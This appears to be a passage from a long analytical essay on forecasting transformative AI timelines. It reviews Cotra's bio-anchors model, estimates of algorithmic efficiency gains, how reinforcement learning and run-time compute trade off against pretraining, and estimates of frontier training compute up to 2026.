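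By early 2025, Cotra's timelines had become much shorter. Agents were on course to master tasks that take experts up to a few hours, and to do so about twice as soon as she had expected. She placed herself close to another forecaster whose view was midway between her 2023 position and Kokotajlo's, which suggests a median of around seven years. She would have adopted Kokotajlo's view if AI had also become a useful personal assistant, but she still got almost nothing from it outside programming.

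Kokotajlo kept his median of 2027. Agents had improved faster than he expected, but large new models had come more slowly, and he suspected that a shortage of data was holding back pretraining. Erdil shortened his estimate from 40 years to 30, or about 2055, and mentioned the growth of AI companies' revenue in particular. He thought progress in staying coherent over long tasks was still on its earlier trend. None of the three gave a new compute requirement as the reason for changing or keeping their date.

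Some of their shorter-term expectations can now be checked. In 2023 Erdil thought AI might win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad in five years, but models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached gold-medal scores in less than two. Kokotajlo's scenario ended with superintelligent AI in the third quarter of 2026. That did not happen, but he had offered the scenario as a thought experiment, and his median was a year later.

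## How better algorithms lower the requirement

Cotra, Davidson and Kokotajlo state their requirements in FLOP with 2020 algorithms. Converting them to a later year's algorithms requires an estimate of how fast algorithms improve. Researchers estimate this by fixing a level of performance and working out how much compute developers needed to reach it in different years.

Small differences in the yearly rate add up quickly. Suppose that transformative AI required 1e34 FLOP in 2020.

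| Yearly gain in efficiency | Gain over six years | Requirement in 2026 | OOMs over GPT-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1x | 1e34 FLOP | +10.5 |
| 1.4x | 7.5x | 1.3e33 FLOP | +9.6 |
| 3x | 730x | 1.4e31 FLOP | +7.6 |
| 6x | 47,000x | 2.1e29 FLOP | +5.8 |

The fastest rate of algorithmic progress Cotra assumed was about 1.4x a year. She wrote that she had spent less time on this part of her model than on any of the other three main parts.

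### Image recognition and Cotra's forecast

Her main source was *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020), which used as its target the accuracy of AlexNet, the 2012 network that set off the wave of interest in neural networks. AlexNet's five best guesses included the right label for 79.1% of the photos it was tested on from ImageNet, a large photo collection. Hernandez and Brown retrained a series of later networks, mostly from public code with its recommended settings, and recorded how much compute each had used when it first matched AlexNet. EfficientNet-b0, from 2019, needed 22 times fewer passes through the photos than AlexNet and half as many FLOP per pass, so it used 44 times less compute. The compute needed therefore halved every 16 months, which means efficiency grew 1.7x a year.

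The 44x figure depends on some arbitrary details. AlexNet reached 78.8% after 62 of its 90 passes, and if its developers had stopped there, the measured gain would have been 30x. Adjusting the learning rate smoothly instead of in steps often raised a newer network's measured efficiency by a factor of two to four.

The same paper gives much faster rates for other tasks. In 2017, the Transformer, the network design that GPT-3 later used, matched a 2014 translation system with 61 times less compute, an improvement of almost 4x a year. Hernandez and Brown thought the image result probably understated progress in the largest AI systems of the time, which played games or processed language.

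Cotra instead adjusted the image result downwards. She reasoned that researchers could optimise directly for a narrow benchmark like ImageNet, but not for a transformative model that didn't exist yet. Such a model might also need separate advances in vision, language and movement. She assumed that the compute requirement would halve every 2 to 3.5 years, depending on the biological estimate, and capped the total improvement by 2100 at 2 to 5 OOMs. Her reasons for caution were sensible, but the choice of images over language mattered a lot because she thought a scaled-up language model might be enough for transformative AI.

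### Language models: about 3x a year

Rerunning a decade of language models would be very expensive, so Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, estimated the trend statistically. They gathered results for about 231 models from 2012 to 2023 on standard tests of predicting text, and fitted a version of the Chinchilla loss formula in which better algorithms act like extra parameters and extra data:

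effective N = N × e^(g × t), effective D = D × e^(h × t).

Here t is the number of years since a base year, and g and h are the growth rates that best fit the results. Compute is proportional to N × D, so better algorithms multiply effective compute by e^(g + h) each year. In Ho and colleagues' preferred version, the compute needed for a given loss halved every 8.4 months, so effective compute grew 2.7x a year. The 95% confidence interval is 4.5 to 14.3 months, or 6.3x to 1.8x a year.

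Combining the ten versions of the formula that predicted best, out of about 90, gave a similar halving time of 7.8 months but an even wider interval, from 1.5 to 17.6 months.

The effects of algorithms and scale are hard to separate in these data because researchers introduced new methods and bigger models at the same time. The method also can't separate better algorithms from better training text. Extrapolated from 2014 to 2023, the trend implies a total gain of about 22,000x, but no comparison in the dataset shows a gain of even 10,000x. The estimate covers only pretraining, so it leaves out later improvements such as fine-tuning and longer reasoning at run time.

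### Where the gains came from

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to account for the 22,000x gain by experiment. They trained a small modern Transformer, then replaced one component at a time with an older version and measured how much more compute the model needed to reach the same loss. Most replacements raised the compute needed by less than a factor of two. The modern Transformer needed 7.9 times less compute than an LSTM, which reads text in order while keeping a running memory and was the leading design before Transformers. Multiplying the separate gains would have predicted 21.7 times, so the improvements partly overlap.

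Most of the remaining gain appears only at larger scale. Gundlach and colleagues trained both designs at several sizes and found that the Transformer's loss falls faster as compute grows. At a lower target loss, its advantage was 29x instead of 7.9x. They then extrapolated to 1.3e22 FLOP, their figure for a notable model in 2023:

- Replacing LSTMs with Transformers scaled by Kaplan's law was worth 352x.
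- Switching from Kaplan's law to Chinchilla's was worth another 3.7x.
- All the other improvements they counted were worth 2.6x together.

The combined gain from better algorithms since 2012 is about 3,360x, or 2.1x a year. Someone training a model with only 1e16 FLOP would have gained perhaps 20x over the same period.

This is lower than the estimate from Ho and colleagues. Gundlach and colleagues compare their total with the 22,000x, but Ho and colleagues count that gain from 2014. Over the eleven years from 2012, a halving every 8.4 months would come to more than 50,000x, so the gap is wider than in that comparison. Better training data could account for some of the difference, since the experiments didn't test it. The economist Whitfill argued in 2025 that correcting for the overlap between scale and algorithms might cut the 22,000x by about a factor of ten, leaving around 2.2x a year.

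The experiments are too small to settle the question. The largest Transformer had 29 million parameters. At 20 tokens per parameter, training it would take about 1e17 FLOP, so the figures for 2023 extrapolate by five orders of magnitude. Those figures are sensitive to how fast the LSTM's loss falls with compute. Researchers have put far more effort into learning to scale Transformers than LSTMs, so better settings for the LSTM might narrow the gap.

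### Why some estimates are much higher

Epoch AI has since estimated algorithmic progress at about 6x a year, with a very wide range. A researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a group concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, estimated that the compute needed to match an earlier frontier model falls by a factor of 16 to 60 each year.

These numbers are so far apart partly because they measure different things. Estimates based on loss on ordinary text miss most of the gains from training after pretraining, while estimates based on the abilities of finished models include them. Matching last year's best model is also easier than building it was, because a developer now knows the goal is achievable, can copy published methods, and may be able to train on text generated by that model.

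Catch-up rates therefore don't apply to AI that nobody has built. If the requirement fell 60x a year, the 1e34 FLOP in the example above would have dropped to 2e23 FLOP by 2026, less than GPT-3 took. Many companies have trained models with that much compute, and none was transformative.

The ordinary measurements may also be too low for forecasting, because they begin when some system first reaches the target and so leave out the improvements that made that first success possible. Hernandez and Brown give the example of DQN, an early system that learned to play Atari games. Scaling DQN to match AlphaGo at Go could easily have taken at least 1,000 times as much compute as AlphaGo did. No benchmark trend would record that gain, because nobody would have paid for the DQN run. Forecasters of transformative AI want the rate of progress before the first success, which nobody has measured.

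### Does one wrong input explain Cotra's late dates?

In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, Alexander attributes Cotra's late date mostly to underestimated algorithmic progress. By his figures, Cotra and Davidson expected effective compute to grow 3.6x a year, but it grew 10.7x, as physical compute grew 3.6x and algorithmic efficiency 3x. They had assumed only about 1.3x for algorithms, which implies about 2.8x for physical compute. Algorithms therefore account for roughly three quarters of the gap between forecast and actual growth, measured in orders of magnitude.

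The 3x is less certain than the other figures. It is Epoch AI's estimate of the trend, and it is in line with the estimate by Ho and colleagues, whose data end in 2023. If we use the 2.1x from Gundlach and colleagues instead, effective compute would have grown by about 7.6x a year. That is still twice what Cotra and Davidson expected, so there is little doubt that they underestimated the growth.

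Alexander relied on John Crox's 2025 check of Davidson's model, but Crox's own account gives algorithms a smaller role than Alexander's does. Crox found that effective compute grew about 2.5x a year in the original interactive model, compared with about 12x in Epoch AI's data. His list of the model's settings implies that physical compute grew about 2x a year and algorithms improved about 1.25x. In Epoch AI's data, physical compute grew 4x to 5x a year and algorithms improved 3x. On these numbers, nearly half of the model's shortfall came from underestimating how fast developers would buy and build computers.

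Crox also changed the compute requirement itself, and his results show how much each change mattered.

| Settings in Davidson's model | Full automation |
|---|---|
| Original | 2040 |
| Epoch AI's growth rates for compute and algorithms | Late 2034 |
| Requirement of 2e32 FLOP instead of 1e36 | 2032 |
| Both changes | Late 2028 |

Alexander writes that Davidson's model gives 2030 with Epoch AI's numbers, but Crox reports that those numbers alone give late 2034. Crox's headline date of around 2030 averages several scenarios. It also depends on the lower requirement, which on its own moved the date more than the faster growth did.

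Crox based the lower requirement on a guess that late-2024 models such as OpenAI's o1 and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet could automate about 2.5% of AI research tasks. He put the best of them at about 1e27 effective FLOP, measured relative to 2022 algorithms. Davidson's model has a gap of 6 orders of magnitude between automating 1% of tasks and automating all of them. Starting from 2.5% leaves a little over 5 orders of magnitude, which gives 2e32 FLOP. Crox admits that the 2.5% is hard to ground in evidence and considers anything from 1% to 10%. In his fastest scenario, which starts from 10% and assumes a narrower gap, AI can do every task by the end of 2026. In his slowest, this takes until about 2036.

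Cotra's model also limits how far algorithms could improve, which is another problem for Alexander's explanation. For the medium-horizon estimate, near the middle of her distribution, she assumed that the requirement would halve every two years and could fall by about 3 OOMs in total. At that pace, algorithms would get close to the limit around 2040, a decade before her median date. At 3x a year, they would reach it by late 2026 and then stop lowering the requirement. The requirement in 2050 would be about the same in both cases, so correcting the pace alone would bring her median forward by only a few years.

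She would also have had to raise the limit to get a date near 2030. A higher limit looks justified, because the extrapolated gain from 2014 to 2023 is already 4.3 OOMs, more than she allowed over eighty years for most of her estimates.

One commenter on the retrospective suspected that social pressure had shaped the result, and that if Cotra had assumed algorithms would improve faster, she might have adjusted something else until the date seemed reasonable again. Alexander replied that Hernandez and Brown's study was the only suitable one available, so she had little room to choose. But the translation result in the same study would have supported a rate of improvement of almost 4x a year. Cotra therefore had more freedom than Alexander suggests, though this doesn't show that she was influenced by what others would find plausible.

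Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, objected that Cotra had used single values for algorithmic progress and chip prices where she should have used probability distributions. Her model gave less than a 10% chance that transformative AI would arrive as early as forecasters typically predicted in 2026. A range of rates of algorithmic progress that included the translation result would have given early dates more weight, even with the same central guess.

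### Is there a single 2020 requirement?

Dividing a 2020 requirement by a yearly gain assumes that better algorithms save the same share of compute at every scale. Gundlach and colleagues instead write the gain as a function of compute, f(C). If the old algorithm needs compute C to get some result, the new one needs C / f(C). The division works if f is constant, but if f grows with C, the gain measured on small models is smaller than the gain on large ones.

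We can calculate f for the switch from Kaplan's law to Chinchilla's using the corrected loss formula. GPT-3 could have reached its loss with about 1.9e23 FLOP if OpenAI had used a smaller model and more text, so the gain at that scale is 1.6x. Training the brain-sized model, with 3e14 parameters, on the 4.7 trillion tokens that are optimal under Kaplan's law takes 8.5e27 FLOP. A smaller model with more data could reach the same loss with about 2.6e26 FLOP, a gain of 32x. A forecaster who measured the gain at GPT-3's scale and applied it to the larger model would overestimate the compute needed by a factor of 20.

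Estimates of algorithmic progress also depend on the choice of baseline. Suppose a developer uses the same mixture-of-experts design every year and only increases the compute. Gundlach and colleagues calculate that the design's advantage over an LSTM would grow by 63% a year, while its advantage over an ordinary Transformer would stay at 2x. Measured against the LSTM, the developer would appear to be making rapid algorithmic progress even though the design hadn't changed.

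Most forecasts of when transformative AI will arrive multiply separate trends for compute and algorithms. If many algorithmic gains appear only at larger scale, a shortage of chips or money would slow both trends. Researchers would also have trouble finding these improvements, because they might look useless in small experiments.

If 2020 methods could not do a task with any amount of compute, the 2020 requirement is infinite, and so is the measured gain from whatever method finally works. Even a finite requirement may mean very little. Hernandez and Brown noted that scaling up an old method until it matches a new one would sometimes take an astronomical amount of compute, and in those cases they recommend looking at the whole curve of performance against compute.

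A shortage of data can also make the number meaningless in practice. At 20 tokens per parameter, a run of 1e34 FLOP would need about 180,000 trillion tokens, roughly 600 times Epoch AI's central estimate for the world's public text. No developer could have carried out that run in 2020, even if the computers had been free. A new method that learns more from each token might make the same result possible, but its value would be hard to express as a saving in FLOP.

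Still, a single number is a tolerable approximation for the period since GPT-3. The biggest gain that depended on scale came from replacing LSTMs with Transformers, and GPT-3 was already a Transformer. When Gundlach and colleagues removed four later improvements from their modern Transformer, its loss fell with compute at nearly the same rate as before. Of the changes they studied, Chinchilla's law is therefore the main one since 2020 whose benefit grows with scale. Its gain for the brain-sized model is 32x, or 1.5 OOMs, which is a large error for a budget but a small one for Cotra's distribution.

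Ho and colleagues also tried formulas in which the benefit of scale changes over time. Over the range of their data, these predicted results about as well as the simpler formula with constant yearly gains. But most of the AI models in the data are far smaller than a transformative one would be, and the data can't rule out gains that depend on scale.

The approximation gets worse the further a forecaster extends it in time or compute. Forecasters can partly fix this by restating the requirement in terms of a more recent year's algorithms, as Crox did with 2022. They then have fewer years of progress to convert, and they can compare the result with models that people have trained. This restatement doesn't account for methods that nobody has invented yet. Cotra treated such breakthroughs separately from steady progress, as a chance that a task might go from impossible to feasible, which a yearly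 rate can't represent.

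## Compute spent on reinforcement learning and at run time

Cotra and most other forecasters in 2020 had in mind one very large training run, after which each use of the model would take little compute. GPT-3 fits this description. Training it took 3.14e23 FLOP, while a 500-token answer takes about 1.75e14 FLOP, less than a billionth as much.

OpenAI's o1, released in late 2024, fits it less well. Developers build a "reasoning model" like this by taking a model that can already predict text and adding reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model attempts problems and training reinforces the attempts that succeed. The finished model writes a long chain of reasoning before each answer. The philosopher Toby Ord, in *How Well Does RL Scale?* (2025), attributes most of the early gains to the longer reasoning. In his example, the chains became about 30 times longer, while RL added around 1%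 to the training compute.

### Trading training compute for run-time compute

A smaller model can sometimes match a larger one by using longer reasoning or making more attempts. This is easiest when a program can check the answers. A model that solves a problem on 0.1% of its attempts has a 63% chance of solving it at least once in 1,000 attempts, and the program can then pick out the correct answer.

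*Trading off compute in training and inference* (Villalobos and Atkinson, 2023) estimated how much extra compute per answer would make up for less training.

| Kind of task | Extra run-time compute | Training compute saved |
|---|---|---|
| Most language tasks that don't need specific facts or very narrow skills | 1 to 2 OOMs | About 1 OOM |
| Tasks with sequential reasoning, or with easier parts | 2 to 3 OOMs | About 2 OOMs |
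| Tasks where attempts and checks are both cheap | 5 to 6 OOMs | 3 to 4 OOMs |

A reasoning task might need a model trained with 1e29 FLOP (+5.5 OOMs over GPT-3) if the model answers in 1,000 tokens. This model would have 29 trillion parameters, at 20 training tokens per parameter, and would use about 5.8e16 FLOP per answer. According to the middle row of the table, a model trained with 1e27 FLOP (+3.5 OOMs) could do the same task with 100 to 1,000 times as much compute per answer. Each token takes the smaller model a tenth as much compute, so it could write 1 million to 10 million tokens per answer.

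The smaller model saves 9.9e28 FLOP in training, but its extra run-time compute cancels that saving after between 2 billion and 17 billion answers. The smaller model is therefore a good choice for a small number of valuable research problems but a poor one for a popular chatbot.

Trading run-time compute for training compute also has a limit. Villalobos and Atkinson looked for the range in which one OOM of either kind of compute replaces at least a sixth of an OOM of the other. For code that was easy to check, the range covered 3 OOMs of training compute and 6 of run-time compute. For code that was hard to check, it covered only 1 OOM of training compute and 1.45 of run-time compute. Combining techniques saves less than the sum of their separate savings, because they often fix the same mistakes. Villalobos and Atkinson expected a total saving of 2 to 3 OOMs at most.

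They also repeated Andy Jones's experiments with programs that play the board game Hex by searching through possible moves. For weak players, 1.6 orders of magnitude more search made up for 1 order of magnitude less training. This tradeoff disappeared as play approached perfection, because no network they tested could play perfectly without search.

These estimates predate reasoning models, and Villalobos and Atkinson had too little data to give a range for chains of thought. *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* (Ruiloba Portilla, 2026) compared newer models on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. Models with a tenth of the training compute needed 1.6 million tokens to reach the score that models with the full amount reached with 111,300. Ruiloba Portilla gives the difference as 1.4 OOMs, but the ratio is about 14, or 1.16 OOMs. The difference in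 FLOP is probably smaller still, since models with less training compute tend to use fewer parameters per token.

In every release period he examined, scores stopped rising beyond some number of tokens. The exchange rate also varied with the task. He compared two OpenAI models released on the same day, one trained with nine times the compute of the other. On SciCode, a test of scientific programming, the larger model gained about five times as much from each extra token. On a test of agents that use tools, the smaller model gained more per token. On at least some of the hard tasks that forecasters care about, long reasoning is therefore a weaker substitute for training.

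### How scores grow with reinforcement-learning compute

*The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) is the largest public study of RL scaling and used more than 400,000 GPU-hours. In most of its experiments, a model with 8 billion parameters made 16 attempts at each of 48 mathematics problems per training step. The training program compared each attempt's reward with the average for the same problem, so the model learned nothing from a problem if all 16 attempts succeeded or all 16 failed.

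They measured the success rate R on 1,000 problems they had held back, and fitted an S-shaped curve to it:

R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B).

R₀ is the starting success rate, A is the ceiling, C is the RL compute, and C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of the possible gain. B sets how steep the curve is. A curve fitted to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of the longest run closely predicted the next 50,000.

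For Khatri and colleagues' best recipe, B was about 2, which means that going from 20% to 80% of the possible gain takes four times the compute. Another factor of four brings the model to 98%, after which more RL of the same kind adds almost nothing. The ceiling here was a success rate of about 61%, and they could raise it with longer reasoning, larger batches or a larger model. A bigger mixture-of-experts model outperformed the 8-billion-parameter model using a sixth of the smaller model's RL compute. RL therefore doesn't remove the need for pretraining, because the quality of the starting model helps determine how much RL can improve it.

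The ceiling is hard to locate early in a run. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) fitted both an S-curve and a straight line against the logarithm of compute. The two were often nearly indistinguishable over the fitted range. When they extended training to almost twice the compute, a model trained on mathematics stayed closer to the straight line, while one trained on mathematics and code leveled off. Predictions held up well for mathematics but were less reliable for coding and planning. Curves like these are not reliable enough to extrapolate over several orders of magnitude.

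The best split between pretraining and RL also changes with scale. In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) trained small models on human chess games and then on chess puzzles with RL. For a model with 20 million parameters, the best share of compute for RL rose from 5% to 32% as the total budget grew. Models with more pretraining also improved faster under RL, and the researchers saw the same pattern in a 1-billion-parameter mathematics model. So a FLOP of RL doesn't replace a fixed amount of pretraining compute.

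### Ord's argument about information

Ord thinks RL is a very inefficient use of compute. In *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025), he compares how much a model can learn per token in pretraining and in RL. For most of a pretraining run, each token gives the model about 3 bits of new information. In RL with pass-or-fail grades, the model may write 10,000 tokens and then receive at most one bit. An agent doing a task that takes a person an hour or two may write a million tokens before receiving that bit.

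A pass/fail grade gives the model at most one bit of information, and only when the model succeeds half the time. At a 1% success rate, a grade gives 0.08 bits on average, because failure is almost certain.

Ord acknowledges that this comparison covers only the most a model could learn. Partial credit can provide more than one bit, and knowing whether a solution worked may be more useful than knowing the exact wording of a forum comment. He suspects that the main drawback will be a loss of breadth. Pretraining taught models thousands of subjects that nobody had targeted, while RL may mainly improve the skills that developers choose to train.

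Ord's other argument uses OpenAI's charts of o1's scores on the AIME mathematics competition. Increasing run-time compute 100-fold raised the score from about 20% to 80%, while the same increase in RL compute raised it only from 33% to 66%. Because that gain is about half as large, Ord estimates that matching the run-time improvement would take 10,000 times as much RL compute. Earlier estimates suggest that using 1,000 times the run-time compute improves a model about as much as using 100 times the pretraining compute, which is roughly the step from one GPT generation to the next. Combining these estimates, one such step through RL alone would take a million times as much RL compute.

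Developers could at first greatly increase the compute spent on reinforcement learning (RL) without adding much to the total, because they started from so little. If pretraining takes 1 unit of compute and RL takes 1% as much, ten times as much RL raises the total from 1.01 to 1.1 units, or 9%. Once RL matches pretraining, the next tenfold increase raises the total from 2 units to 11, or 5.5 times. A chart from xAI suggested that RL compute for its Grok 4 had matched pretraining compute by July 2025.

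The low information content of RL doesn't by itself explain the shallow slope. If a model learned a ten-thousandth as much from each FLOP of RL as from a FLOP of pretraining, the curve would shift to the right by 4 orders of magnitude but rise just as steeply. The slope would flatten only if RL became less efficient as training went on, for example because the model's attempts got longer.

Epoch AI replied to Ord in *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026), agreeing that the gains from RL come largely with longer outputs. But it considered the 10,000-fold figure weak, because OpenAI had removed the numbers from the charts' compute axes and Ord had read the slopes from a few points. Khatri and colleagues' RL recipe had more than twice the slope of an older one, so a better method could change the result substantially.

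Epoch AI also doubted that run-time costs would stay high. In April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini used about 43 million tokens to score 27% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. In December, GPT-5.2 reached the same score with about 5 million tokens, at a third of the cost. Epoch AI roughly estimates that the cost of a given ability falls by a factor of 5 to 10 each year, though it warns that small models trained to imitate larger ones may do better on benchmarks than in real work.

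I find the reply convincing on the million-fold figure, which multiplies several rough estimates. But it leaves Ord's point about budgets standing.

### The 2020 worry about long tasks

Ord's argument closely resembles Cotra's concern about effective horizon length, the amount of experience a model needs for each useful training signal. An attempt of a million tokens is about 200,000 subjective seconds, or 2.3 days, which falls in Cotra's medium-horizon class. In both arguments, a task that is ten times longer requires ten times as much compute for each signal.

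In Cotra's formula, the number of signals a model needs depends on its size, and is about 220 billion for a model with 14 billion parameters. Cheng and colleagues trained a model of that size for 200 steps, each with 512 problems and 16 attempts per problem. Those 1.6 million attempts were less than a hundred-thousandth of what the formula requires, but they were enough to improve the model's mathematics consistently.

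Their analysis of the model's solutions suggests why so few were enough. After RL, the model used an average of 2.66 different strategies per question, down from 3.24, and only 12.7% of its solutions used a strategy that was missing from 16 attempts by the original model. Choosing among eight strategies the model already knows takes three bits, while learning a new one from pass-or-fail grades could take far more.

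Tests that allowed many attempts support the same conclusion. RL usually improved the model's first attempt at mathematics problems, but when the original and RL-trained models each had 1,024 attempts, the original often solved more. In such cases, RL provides in advance some of the improvement that repeated attempts would provide at run time. One exception was a planning puzzle called BoxNet, where RL raised the success rate from 3.8% to 9.9% with one attempt and from 34% to 51% with 1,024.

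Cotra's worry therefore looks too pessimistic for skills that pretraining already provides in some form, but it may be justified for skills missing from the available text.

### Why GPT-5 took less training compute than GPT-4.5

Before GPT-5, each new GPT generation used about 100 times as much training compute as the last. To continue that trend, GPT-5 would have needed about 1e27 FLOP for pretraining (+3.5 OOMs over GPT-3), according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) concludes that GPT-5 probably used less than GPT-4.5, a larger model that OpenAI released earlier that year.

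Developers had usually used about 100 times as much compute for pretraining as for later training, so tripling the later training added only 2% to the total. With the new reasoning methods, that tripling was at least as useful as tripling pretraining. Epoch AI estimates that these methods let developers reach the same performance with about a tenth of the pretraining compute. In its illustration, developers could match a model that cost $200 million to pretrain and $2 million to train further by spending $20 million on pretraining and $2 million on later training.

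OpenAI could have applied the same methods to GPT-4.5. But experiments on a larger model take more time and compute, good RL problems were scarce, and competitors were ahead in coding. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI did as much RL as it could on a smaller model in the time it had.

Epoch AI expected the dip to be temporary. It cited an estimate that developers could increase RL compute tenfold every four months. At that pace, RL compute would grow from 1% of pretraining compute to 100% in eight months, and further growth would require a larger total budget. Epoch AI therefore forecast that GPT-6 would probably use more training compute than GPT-4.5.

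GPT-5 outperformed GPT-4.5 on many useful tasks, although its training compute was fewer OOMs above GPT-3's. Training compute relative to GPT-3 still describes the size of a training run, but it is no longer a reliable way to rank models, even those released by the same company within a year. Forecasters can treat the tenfold saving in pretraining as algorithmic progress. If their yearly rate of progress already includes reasoning methods, subtracting another OOM for longer thinking at run time would count part of the same gain twice.

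### What a full compute account would include

A replacement for the single total could include five kinds of compute.

| Component | Published figures | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | About 99% of the final run before reasoning models | None for open models; closed developers rarely publish it |
| Reinforcement learning | 3.75% of pretraining for DeepSeek's R1-Zero; about equal for Grok 4 | Chip-hours and FLOP give different shares |
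| Synthetic data | Rarely published | Whether to include the training of the model that wrote the data |
| Experiments | Most of OpenAI's compute in 2024 | One experiment may benefit many models |
| Run-time use | Depends on the task and the number of users | Keeps growing after release |

The R1-Zero figure comes from Khatri and colleagues and is a share of chip-hours. The share of FLOP is probably lower, because chips usually do fewer operations per second when generating text than in pretraining. RL also needs something to grade the attempts, sometimes another large model. *Where Should RL Post-Training Compute Go?* (2026) includes the grader's compute in the RL budget, which seems right.

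The figure for experiments is from Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025*, which relies on media reports. Epoch AI also estimates that OpenAI's spending on compute for research and training rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025. So GPT-5 probably took more compute to develop than GPT-4.5, even though its final training run was smaller.

An invented example shows how much the total depends on which components are counted. A developer pretrains a model with 1e26 FLOP and uses the same amount for RL. An older model with a trillion active parameters, trained with 5e26 FLOP, writes 10 trillion tokens of the training data, which takes 2e25 FLOP. Experiments take 8e26 FLOP.

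| What the total includes | FLOP | OOMs over GPT-3 |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining only | 1e26 | +2.5 |
| Pretraining and RL | 2e26 | +2.8 |
| Also writing the synthetic data | 2.2e26 | +2.8 |
| Also training the model that wrote it | 7.2e26 | +3.4 |
| Also experiments | 1.5e27 | +3.7 |

The total for pretraining and RL is the most suitable figure to compare with the 2020 estimates, which cover the training of one model and leave out experiments. An estimate of the compute needed to build the model from scratch should also include the older model's training compute, because the developer could not have produced the same data without that model. But if ten models learn from the older model's output, adding its full training compute to each one would count it ten times.

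Another option is to keep the numbers separate, which avoids assuming that a FLOP is equally useful at every stage. Ruiloba Portilla describes a proposal by MIRI for an international agreement that would prohibit training runs above 1e24 FLOP and post-training above 1e23 FLOP. A forecaster who prefers a single number could convert everything into equivalent pretraining compute, but the results on RL show how uncertain the conversion rates are.

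Run-time compute depends on how often people use the model, so it doesn't fit well into a training total. It makes more sense to state it per task, next to the training compute and the score. In the earlier example, one model would be listed with 1e29 FLOP of training and 5.8e16 FLOP per answer, and the other with 1e27 FLOP of training and 5.8e18 to 5.8e19 FLOP per answer. A forecast that gives only the training figure would make them look 2 OOMs apart, although they can do the same task.

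## How far the scale-up has gone, and what it shows about the estimates

The training run is the only part of an AI model's compute with a public record going back to GPT-3, and that record is thin for 2026. Epoch AI puts the largest known run, for xAI's Grok 4, at about 5e26 FLOP, roughly 1,600 times GPT-3's. The only higher figure in the table is a guess from *Model size scaling in 2023-2031* by Vladimir Nesov, who writes about AI hardware.

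| Model | Year | Training compute | OOMs over GPT-3 | Source of the figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 2020 | 3.14e23 FLOP | 0 | OpenAI |
| PaLM | 2022 | 2.5e24 FLOP | +0.9 | Published size and tokens |
| GPT-4 | 2023 | 2e25 FLOP | +1.8 | Epoch AI, from secondhand reports |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 2024 | 3.8e25 FLOP | +2.1 | Published size and tokens |
| Grok 4 | 2025 | 5e26 FLOP | +3.2 | Epoch AI |
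| Claude Mythos | 2026 | 1.3e27 FLOP | +3.6 | Nesov |
| GPT-6 Astra | 2026 | No published total | Unknown | None |

Epoch AI estimates that training compute for the leading language models has grown about 5x a year since 2020, with a 90% range of 4x to 6x. Growth from GPT-3 to Grok 4 was only about 4x a year, probably because GPT-3 was unusually large for its time. Epoch AI's September 2026 summary still lists Grok 4 as the largest known training run, so it gives no higher figure for Astra, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 or any other 2026 model.

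### Estimating a run from outside

If a developer publishes a model's size and the amount of data it was trained on, anyone can estimate its training compute with the 6ND rule. Otherwise, outsiders work from the chips and the running time, and guess whatever the developer has kept secret. When even the hardware is unknown, Epoch AI fits curves relating other models' benchmark scores to their compute, then uses the curves to estimate the new model's compute from its scores. Estimates made this way can't be used to test whether compute predicts ability, because they assume that it does.

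Epoch AI gives each estimate of training compute a 90% range. The range extends by a factor of 3 either way when the details are public, 10 when Epoch has to make stronger assumptions, and 31 when it is mostly speculating. The estimate for GPT-4, 2e25 FLOP, is in the last group, so its range runs from 6e23 to 6e26 FLOP, or from twice GPT-3's compute to more than Grok 4's.

Nesov explains his figure for Mythos in a comment on *My picture of the present in AI*. He assumes that Anthropic used 300 megawatts for the run, out of the 1 to 2 gigawatts that a leading AI company had in late 2025. This would power about 200,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, with a combined peak of 4e20 FLOP/s in 8-bit arithmetic. Over three months at 40% utilisation, the total is

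4e20 × 0.4 × 7.9e6 seconds ≈ 1.3e27 FLOP.

The 300 megawatts and the three months are both guesses.

We can estimate Astra's training compute in a similar way. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that it was OpenAI's largest run so far, on more than 100,000 GPUs in Texas. If each GPU is about 2.5 times as fast as an H100 and the run lasted three months at 40% utilisation, it used 8e26 FLOP in 16-bit arithmetic or 1.6e27 in 8-bit (+3.4 to +3.7 OOMs). PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used* (2026) describes the hardware as 100,000 server racks, but this must be a mistake, because at 72 GPUs per rack that would be 7.2 million GPUs, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, spoke of GPUs, not racks.

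Epoch AI counts 8-bit and 16-bit operations equally, although 8-bit operations are less precise and chips can do about twice as many of them per second. Up to 0.3 OOMs of the recent growth may therefore come from using less precise operations.

### Which estimates the frontier has passed

The 2020 requirements assume 2020 algorithms, so we should compare them with effective compute. The table assumes a large training run in 2026 uses 1e27 physical FLOP and applies three rates of algorithmic progress over six years. The last column uses the same rough version of Cotra's distribution as the earlier calculations.

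| Yearly gain from algorithms | Effective compute in 2020 terms | OOMs over GPT-3 | Cotra's probability that less is enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.1x | 9e28 FLOP | +5.4 | 10% |
| 3x | 7e29 FLOP | +6.4 | 14% |
| 6x | 5e31 FLOP | +8.2 | 24% |

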